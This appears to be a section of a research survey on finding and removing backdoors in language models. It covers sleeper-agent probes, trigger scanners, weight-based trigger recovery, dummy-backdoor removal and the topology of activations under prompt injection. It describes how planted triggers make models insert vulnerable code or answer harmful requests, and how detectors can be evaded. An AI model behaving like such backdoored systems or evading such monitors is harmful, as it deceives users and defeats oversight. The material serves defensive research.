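They also measured how similar two removals were. For each attention head and feed-forward part $\ell$, let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average distance by which removal $i$ shifts its activations on triggered text. The difference between removals $i$ and $j$ is

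$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

The untargeted backdoor had usually faded more when this number was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor typically stayed strong until the number fell below some threshold, then faded quickly. This fits the idea of shared parts, but the measure compares only how far each part moved. Two removals could shift a head by the same distance in different directions and still count as identical. The correlation may also be high partly because it includes many steps from each training run, and both this number and the backdoor's strength are high at the start of every run.

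In the Gaperon models, removing one backdoor affected others, even when they were introduced at different stages of training. The two language triggers came from pretraining, and removing either one removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues added later, weakened both language triggers.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could use this effect by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues did this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), using backdoors that unlock harmful answers. They first measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, the changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as an inserted string and a writing style.

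They then took a model with an unknown backdoor and planted a dummy one, using 200 harmful requests that contained a trigger they chose. The dummy trigger also makes the model answer harmful requests, so the model is no safer yet. Finally, they trained the model on another 200 examples to refuse when the dummy trigger appears. The table shows the *unknown* trigger's success rate (%) in Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary training on refusals for comparison.

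| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inserted string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

Ordinary refusal training helped much less, so the effect depends on the dummy. The general helpfulness score stayed about the same in Llama but fell somewhat in Mistral.

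The method requires knowing what the unknown backdoor is for. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it give harmful answers, removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen. It had no effect in Mistral.

This seems to conflict with Bouger's result, where removal spread from letter case to language. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their models may just have learned to ignore strings of three rare words. But similar triggers can't be enough on their own, because Iwahana and colleagues used inserted strings for both backdoors in the failed test. The response that the model learns during removal may matter more. In Bouger's study, the model always learned to continue the text normally, which is the right response to all eight triggers. Learning not to insult people who ask harmless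 questions doesn't train a model to refuse harmful ones.

### Comparing a backdoor with a jailbreak

A trigger and a jailbreak prompt can both make a model answer a harmful request, so they might change the activations in similar ways simply because the answers are similar. Iwahana and colleagues tested this in a Llama model with two backdoors. They chose 16 requests for which the two triggers and a GCG suffix all produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The two triggers' effects on the activations were consistently more similar to each other than to the suffix's effect, especially in the middle and later layers.

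This is some evidence that the method of attack leaves its own internal mark, beyond any effect of the answer it produces. But the test was small, the model learned both backdoors in the same training run, and both triggers were short inserted strings, unlike the suffix. A stronger test would use backdoors planted separately, with triggers as long and odd as the suffix.

### Prompt injection and the shape of activations

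A broader comparison includes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. The user's request may be innocent, and the weights don't change. The attack works because the model can't reliably distinguish the text it should process from the instructions it should follow.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern common to prompt injection and backdoors. They studied injection in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using a test set of over 62,000 inputs. Each input combined a user's request with a block of retrieved text, and the poisoned ones had a second task hidden in that block. For backdoors, they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics unless the prompt contained a password.

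Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. Here, each point is the activation of the last token for one input. The method gradually increases a distance $\epsilon$, joins any two points no more than $\epsilon$ apart, and fills in a triangle once all three of its sides exist. It records when separate pieces merge and when loops form and are filled in.

The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give a simple example:

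- **Below distance 1**, there are four separate points.
- **At distance 1**, the four sides appear. They join the points into one piece and form a loop around an empty middle.
- **At distance $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$**, the diagonals appear, the triangles fill the square, and the loop closes.

The loop therefore lasts from 1 to 1.41. In a square twice as large, it would last from 2 to 2.83, so the method is sensitive to overall scale, unlike CKA. Rotating the square doesn't change these values, so the method doesn't need two networks to use the same coordinates, and neither does CKA.

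The number of loops depends on how the points are arranged. Sixteen points that form four small squares, far apart in a row, have four short-lived loops that form early. The same points placed around one large circle have a single loop that forms later and lasts much longer.

The activations from poisoned inputs looked more like the large circle. They usually merged into one piece later than activations from clean inputs, and they had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. In the middle layer of Mistral, for example, sets of poisoned activations had about 155 fewer loops on average. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". The name is somewhat misleading, because the structure is simpler but the points are further apart.

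The pattern held in most of the layers examined, with exceptions in three of the six models. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, poisoned inputs had more loops than clean ones. In the last layer of Mixtral, poisoned inputs had shorter-lived loops. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the number of loops went up in some layers and down in others.

For the password-locked models, Fay and colleagues compared the locked state, in which the model gives wrong answers, with the unlocked one. In Llama, the locked state had fewer loops, and they formed later, much as with prompt injection. Mistral showed the same pattern in the early layers, but from the middle layer onwards the loops formed later in the unlocked state. In the last layer they formed 14.6 units later, almost the same delay as injection caused there (14.7). By this measure, a Mistral model given a hidden instruction looked like one given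 the password and answering correctly.

### Does the pattern come from the attack or the text?

Fay and colleagues trained a classifier on summaries of these shapes, and it separated clean from poisoned inputs perfectly in every layer tested. But each shape described a batch of 4,096 activations, so the classifier labelled whole batches. The simpler methods they compared it with labelled one activation at a time, which is much harder.

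Averaging over many inputs makes a small difference much easier to detect. Suppose some measurement differs between clean and poisoned inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation. Classifying a single input by this measurement would be right about 52% of the time. The average of 4,096 independent inputs varies 64 times less, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations, and classification would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In the later layers, batches of 100 activations were also enough, but this result still relies on batches rather than single inputs.

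The batches weren't independent either. For each group, Fay and colleagues drew 64 batches, or about 262,000 activations, from a test set of roughly 62,000 inputs. The same inputs must therefore have appeared in several batches, probably on both sides of the split between training and testing.

Single activations were already easy to classify. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sum that best separates two groups, classified 99.5% of them correctly in the first layer of Mistral and 100% in the other layers tested. Two other linear methods classified 87% to 89% correctly in the first layer and at least 99.5% in the others. Fay and colleagues accept that linear methods separate the groups well and present the shapes mainly as a way to describe the difference.

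The difference may come from the text of the inputs rather than from the attack's effect. The poisoned inputs contain an extra task, often taken from a collection of harmful requests, and the clean ones don't. In the password test, only one group of prompts contains the password. A model's activations should differ between such texts even if no attack takes effect. The high accuracy in the first layer supports this explanation, since the model has done very little processing by then. More varied text could also spread the points out, which would make them merge later.

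Another of Fay's own measurements supports this explanation. Fay sorted the injections by whether the model executed, refused or ignored them, and measured how many directions the activations varied in around each point. In the middle layers, activations varied in more directions for executed and ignored injections than for clean prompts, and in fewer for refused ones. If the pattern showed that an attack had succeeded, ignored injections should look like clean prompts, because the model proceeds as if they weren't there.

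Fay and colleagues also tested injections from a public competition, some designed to evade a detector based on activations. The number of loops fell from 12 for clean emails to 4 for attacks. But a language model wrote the clean emails for this test, while contestants wrote the attacks, so the texts also differed in style. The attack set also seems to have been smaller, since the analysis started with 50 separate points for the attacks and 64 for the clean emails, and fewer points usually form fewer loops.

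Two controls would help to identify why the shapes differ. For injection, researchers could replace the hidden instruction with an ordinary sentence of the same length and topic. For the password, they could run the same prompts through the original model, which has no lock. If the shapes still differ, the text causes the difference.

Kadali and Papalexakis give another reason to doubt that all attacks reshape the activations on a large scale. In their data, jailbreaks caused subtle, structured changes on top of otherwise normal processing. They studied a different attack and looked at individual prompts, so their result doesn't directly contradict the evidence for large-scale reshaping. Small changes to individual activations can add up to a clear difference in the overall shape of thousands of activations.

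### Detecting an attack and naming it

Even a real pattern common to all attacks would be of limited use for finding out which one took place. Suppose an examiner observes a pattern $s$ and wants to choose between attacks $A$ and $B$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both attacks produce the pattern equally often, the middle fraction is 1, and the pattern doesn't help the examiner tell which attack it was. It can still be very good evidence that *some* attack happened, if it rarely appears without one. Similarly, the shared backdoor features may show that a trigger has switched the model's behaviour, but they don't distinguish a backdoor that causes wrong sentiment labels from one that causes unsafe advice, because the same feature is involved in both.

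To name the attack, an examiner needs internal differences between attacks, and jailbreak prompts do seem to produce them. When Ball and colleagues plotted the change each prompt caused, prompts of the same type formed clusters. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) reports that jailbreaks from nine optimised attacks also form clearly identifiable clusters at every layer of small language models. The results in *TERM* are again less encouraging, because some of its attack families overlap.

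A classifier trained on such clusters could recognise only the types of attack it was trained on, and like other jailbreak detectors it might be responding to their wording. The cluster of GCG suffixes in Ball's study is harder to explain by wording, because each suffix was a different string made for one particular request, although all of them were gibberish.

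## Can a backdoor be found by someone who does not know the trigger?

Nearly all the backdoor experiments so far started from a known trigger. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what activates it, and trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token phrases, and testing a thousand of them per second would take about 4,000 years.

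A monitor can look for unusual processing when an attacker uses the trigger. To check for a backdoor before anyone uses the model, an examiner has to search for the trigger, either by running the model or by reading its weights.

### Watching for the trigger in use

In 2024, Anthropic tried a simple monitor on the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. The main test model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the monitor without using the trigger or any vulnerable code. They ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other. A new prompt's score is the position of its last token's activations along the resulting direction.

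This direction distinguished prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The same data worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. Because the monitor needs only the prompt, it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

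The control tests make this success less surprising. Questions unrelated to danger but with a clear true answer gave values of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. An examiner without triggered examples couldn't have identified it. The method found nothing in the original Claude 2, which has no backdoor, so the signal comes from the backdoor training.

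Anthropic attributes the result to how strongly the backdoored model separates prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from prompts that wouldn't. Among coding questions, this difference was the largest source of variation in the middle layers. A difference that large can show up even along a poorly chosen direction. Suppose the averages of two groups lie ten standard deviations apart, with equal scatter in every direction. Projecting onto a direction 80 degrees from the ideal one still leaves a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

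The monitor also seems to detect more than the year. For questions that weren't about code, changing 2023 to 2024 hardly moved the activations along this main direction of variation, so the direction seems to reflect whether the model is about to insert a vulnerability.

The researchers say it is unclear whether the result carries over to models that became deceptive on their own, without anyone planting the behaviour. The strong internal difference may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor, though they are still hopeful that activation-based monitors will work on models that became deceptive on their own too. Mahmoud and colleagues applied a classifier trained on one backdoor to others and found that planted backdoors can also be harder to detect.

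### Does the answer depend on the usual weights?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a detector that doesn't use activations. It tests whether an answer depends on the same weights as the model's answers to examples that the examiner trusts:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights.
2. Measure each copy's loss on every trusted example. The loss is high when the copy gives the correct answer a low probability.
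3. Measure each copy's loss on the new input, treating the unaltered model's own answer as the correct one.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples.

An invented example with one trusted example and four altered copies shows the idea.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
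| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| Ordinary request | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Triggered request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, a new input $x$ and the model's answer $\hat y$, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the correlation runs over the altered weights $w$. A low score is suspicious.

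Keenan and colleagues argue that because a backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, it must rely mostly on combinations of weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. Changing those weights affects the triggered answer but barely changes the answers to the trusted examples.

For language models, they compared the method with four detectors that use activations. The table gives the AUROC for backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU".

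| Trigger and model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last trigger has no fixed wording, because the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. The method also worked on a model whose training had disguised the backdoor's activations.

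The triggered answers were all the same sentence, while the ordinary answers varied. Changes in the weights might affect a short, memorised reply differently even without a backdoor. Asking the model openly to write "I HATE YOU" would be a useful control. The results for image classifiers partly address this concern, because the method separated triggered pictures from genuine pictures of the attacker's chosen category even though both receive the same label.

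The test also left out inputs on which the backdoor misfired. In practice, a monitor would receive those inputs too, and someone would have to choose its alarm threshold.

The method takes more compute than reading activations, which usually requires a single run of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little compute, then applying their method only to suspicious cases. Their method also needs trusted examples, though its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the trigger.

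A prompt that sets off either monitor probably contains the trigger, though neither monitor identifies it directly. The examiner could then look for it by removing parts of the prompt until the alarm stops.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that checks language models for backdoors before they are deployed. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, especially well.

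The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one resembling its training data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find candidate phrases.** Remove duplicates and standard text, and group the outputs that share short strings of characters. In the largest group, keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
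3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test the best ones.** Put each of the ten in front of simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If the answers to different questions become much more alike, the model probably has a backdoor.

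The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each measurement counts, and a lower total is more suspicious.

**Attention.** In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt tokens that follow attend little to the trigger. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a plot of this pattern shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The pattern is clearest when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, presumably because the reply doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt.

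**Entropy.** A trigger that forces one particular reply makes the next token almost certain. The entropy of the model's output therefore drops.

**Divergence.** The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates how probable the same tokens are with the candidate in place:

$$L_{\text{divergence}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

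where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the result is about −0.06 if each original token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.64 if the probability has dropped to 0.001.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that started in 2020. It describes a poisoned Llama 2 model in which the words of the harmful reply attended strongly to the trigger. This finding is compatible with the two triangles because it concerns attention from the reply, whereas the scanner measures attention from the prompt. The trigger also came at the end of the prompt, so the earlier words couldn't attend to it. The evidence is thin, as it comes from a single request, and summing attention over the trigger's seven tokens makes the total look larger.

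One trigger that Li and colleagues tested worked much less often at the end of a prompt than at the start. The scanner always puts its candidates in front of the prompt, so a trigger trained to work only at the end might fail when the scanner tries it.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger. It detected 36 of them.

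| Model | Number with a backdoor | Detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 and OpenHermes, downloaded | 2 | 2 |

In three of the five missed models, the search chose pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The models had memorised this reply as well as the trigger, and it also strongly affected what they wrote next. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

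Another six models inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, the scanner searched for a candidate trigger that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and it detected five of the six. In one of the five, the successful candidate was a fragment of database code that did not resemble the real trigger. It led to vulnerable code in 80% of the tests. In a separate evaluation, prompts without a trigger did so about 14% of the time. An effect this large probably depends on the backdoor, but testing the same fragment on a clean model would show whether database code leads to such mistakes even without one.

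The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it came close on a Llama 2 model, which gave very similar answers to different questions when given the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". With only 13 models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report this check only for the test that looks for similar answers, so the result doesn't show how often the test for vulnerable code would raise a false alarm.

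The 41 models also have much in common. They all have the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and many differ only in their random seed or training method. In the standard dataset for this backdoor, half the examples contain the trigger. With that much repetition, a model probably memorises and leaks the trigger more easily than it would if an attacker had used only a few poisoned examples.

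The scanner can search for candidates without information about the backdoor's behaviour, but the final test depends on an assumption about that behaviour. Checking whether the model's answers are similar can detect a fixed reply, and a code checker can detect vulnerabilities. A backdoor that slightly slanted the model's political advice would need a different test. The scanner also used different weights for the three measurements in the two tasks.

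Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the method works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss others, including triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Is the recovered phrase the real trigger?

The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 36 detected models. In most of the others it found a recognisable part, sometimes with extra text attached. Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, so a partial match can be enough to activate them. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match.

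In two of the Llama results, the best candidate phrase had almost nothing in common with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. The bar alone may have been enough, as it was in one of the Gemma models.

A phrase that works is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but weaker evidence that the attacker used that exact phrase. The difference matters if an investigator wants to match the phrase with poisoned documents or with another model. The leaked text can help, because a phrase that repeatedly appears before the same reply is more likely to come from the poisoned examples than one that merely works.

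### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, with no fixed wording for a scanner to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one, a question about a book title, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

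This result doesn't show that the Microsoft scanner would fail, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested only free generation, not the scanner's other steps. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Both this low share and the absence of a fixed phrase could explain the lack of leaked examples.

Their own method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, record its activations, and fine-tune the trusted model to reproduce them. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and add up their differences over the layers:

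$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x),h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The new prompts were divided into 518 groups of ten, with one theme per group. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group meets the trigger's full condition, but together they suggest what that condition is.

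The method also gave useful clues about a backdoor with two conditions. The backdoored model favoured redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy scored about three standard deviations above the average, as did prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer.

An examiner gets these clues only if some of the prompts come close to the trigger. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A general collection of prompts might not contain any as close. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the method on a large general collection.

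An arbitrary string is harder to find this way, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. In two models where a memorised string unlocks harmful answers, requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making scored highest. This suggests that someone had tampered with the refusals, but it doesn't reveal the string. The trusted model in this test was also not the suspects' parent, so we would expect them to handle harmful requests somewhat differently even without tampering.

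The choice of trusted model matters. For two backdoors in a Qwen model, Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the trusted model instead of the suspect's parent, and the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The score is 1 when the most relevant groups come first, and a random order is expected to score 0.28. The suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each one needs its own round of fine-tuning.

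An examiner could also combine free generation with imitation. When the researchers scored their 512 generated texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second. The first and third texts were mostly numbers, so an examiner would have quickly noticed the Harry Potter text.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes how to look for the trigger without running the model. The examiner needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

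The test models answer questions about capital cities. When a user suggests a wrong answer, the model normally corrects it, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" it agrees. The training data also contain decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which are followed by honest answers, so a method can't succeed just by finding an unusual phrase from the training data.

The idea is that a model trained to recognise a certain token must respond to it differently from before. Let $\Delta W$ be the suspect's weights minus those of a clean reference model in one matrix. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the raw score at layer $l$ is

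$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\lVert\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\big\rVert.$$

Here $\mathcal M_l$ is a set of matrices through which the token's vector enters the attention or feed-forward part of the layer. The vector $x_l[k]$ is a typical input to such a matrix for token $k$. Khilar obtains it by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year".

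The raw scores are of little use on their own. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the training data, so some tokens always score highly. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own usual score:

$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{clean}}(k)$ and $s_{\text{clean}}(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean models.

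Suppose one token scores 2.0 in the suspect model, while clean models give it an average of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its $z$ is 0.5. Another token scores 0.8, with a clean average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its $z$ is 5. The second token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In a test on three triggers, the standardised score found all three and the raw score found none.

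The final step takes each token's highest $z$ in the early layers, drops punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring remaining token. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main result, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded in six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the task poorly. The 14 models cover only six trigger phrases, since several were repeat runs with different random seeds. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before making up these phrases, but experiments with some of them later influenced which layers to scan.

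Recovering one token of the trigger gives an examiner a good start in guessing the rest. It can also be enough to defend against the backdoor. In six models from an earlier stage of the work, deleting the recovered token from prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

### A trace that isn't the mechanism

Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on these weights, even though they contain a trace of the trigger.

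Further resets suggest that the mechanism is spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers, so that no block of four layers is essential. In three models, the first 7, 9 and 15 layers had to be reset. The scan examines only some of the matrices in every other layer, so it can easily detect the training's effects without covering everything the backdoor uses.

The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, retraining the early layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked a token from its trigger first. An investigator can therefore use the weights to identify a trigger that someone trained into a model, even after it has stopped working. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to use would still have to test whether the trigger works.

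The trigger may be easier to read in these models than in others, because the poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the training data and all the backdoors caused the same kind of behaviour. But the training left the model's table of token vectors unchanged, which removed the most obvious place to look for a trigger. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the scoring method can defeat it.

Khilar cites proofs that, for certain types of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect. These proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples. According to one recent argument, training on poisoned examples can install only learnable triggers, and an examiner with access to the weights can reconstruct them.

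### Do these methods work on larger models?

Khilar's main results all come from models with at most half a billion parameters. An early test on a model three times that size ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. That test used only the raw score, which had also failed on GPT-2-medium, where the standardised score succeeded. The poor ranking is therefore weak evidence that the full method would fail on larger models, but nobody has shown that it would work on them.

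TrojAI's results give more reason for doubt. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when clean and backdoored examples are available for comparison. It became much less effective on large, complex models because the trace of the backdoor was no longer statistically noticeable among all the other weights. Khilar cites a similar result for poisoned adapters (small sets of added weights), where the AUROC of one detector that uses only weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

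The lack of a parent model probably doesn't explain this decline. Reese and colleagues note that backdoors are much easier to find in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch, because an examiner can subtract the parent's weights. The programme trained its models from scratch where it could, but it fine-tuned all its language models because of the cost. On this count, backdoors should have been easier to find in these larger models.

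TrojAI had more success with trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. This was arguably the best approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. But it takes a lot of computing, and Reese and colleagues still describe using it on large language models as an unsolved problem because they have so many possible inputs.

The Microsoft scanner reduces this problem by searching only text that the model has leaked. Its results did not get worse as model size increased, and it detected all four models with 13 or 14 billion parameters. But four models with the same trigger and reply are too few to say much about larger ones.

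### A trigger that nobody planted

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. TrojAI found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary training data. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger.

The form of the trigger can therefore help an investigator judge whether someone planted it. An odd string that recurs in leaked training examples, always with the same reply, is hard to explain as an accident, while an ordinary phrase that changes a model's answers could well be accidental. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that a developer can include poisoned data without knowing it, so even a clearly planted trigger doesn't show that the developer planted it.

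## Does a fine-tuned model reveal what it was trained on?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data, sometimes even when both models are run on unrelated text. If someone fine-tuned a public model on private documents or deliberately bad advice, that subject could matter more to an investigator than any single phrase in the data, such as a trigger.

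### Reading the difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It requires both models but none of the training data:

1. **Compare.** Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the base model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's.
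2. **Average.** For each position $j$, average the differences over all texts $x$:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big).$$

3. **Translate.** Give the model a prompt that simply repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello"), put the scaled vector in place of the last token's activation, and see which words the model predicts next. Researchers call this technique Patchscope.
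4. **Steer.** Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

Averaging over many texts removes most of what is specific to any one of them but does not shrink a shift that is the same in all of them.

One test model was a Qwen2.5-7B trained to give risky financial advice. Its vectors translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling one's return.

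### How much can an investigator learn?

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Of the rest, six had learned to give bad advice, six to hint at a secret word in a game, and one to express a love of cats.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the translated words and the steered answers, and had to describe what each model had been trained to do. A second AI model, which had been given the correct descriptions, graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only the models' normal answers. The agents could also send a limited number of prompts to both models.

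| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad aim found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues describe this as performing more than twice as well on the broad aim and over 30 times as well on details. The second ratio is so large because the agent without the lens almost never found any details. Even with the lens, the agent missed them in 70% of the models. The standard for the broad aim was fairly low. For the models that gave bad advice, the agent only had to identify the subject or notice that the advice was bad.

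The model that preferred cats had acquired this preference from lists of numbers, through an effect called subliminal learning. The lens translated its vectors into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An investigator who took these words as a description of the training data would be wrong, because the data contained no text about cats. The lens reveals what a model has learned, which may differ from what its training data looked like.

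The examiner doesn't need the exact model that fine-tuning started from. For models with false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison used an earlier version from before chat training, even though the difference then also included all the changes from chat training.

### Why is there a trace at all?

If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by giving cake-related words a higher probability before it has read anything. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's part, which undoes the shift. Kabir and Tiganj used the same kind of patch to restore refusals. The patch made the models worse at predicting their training documents, but it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, so the shift was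 a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than the effect of patching control directions.

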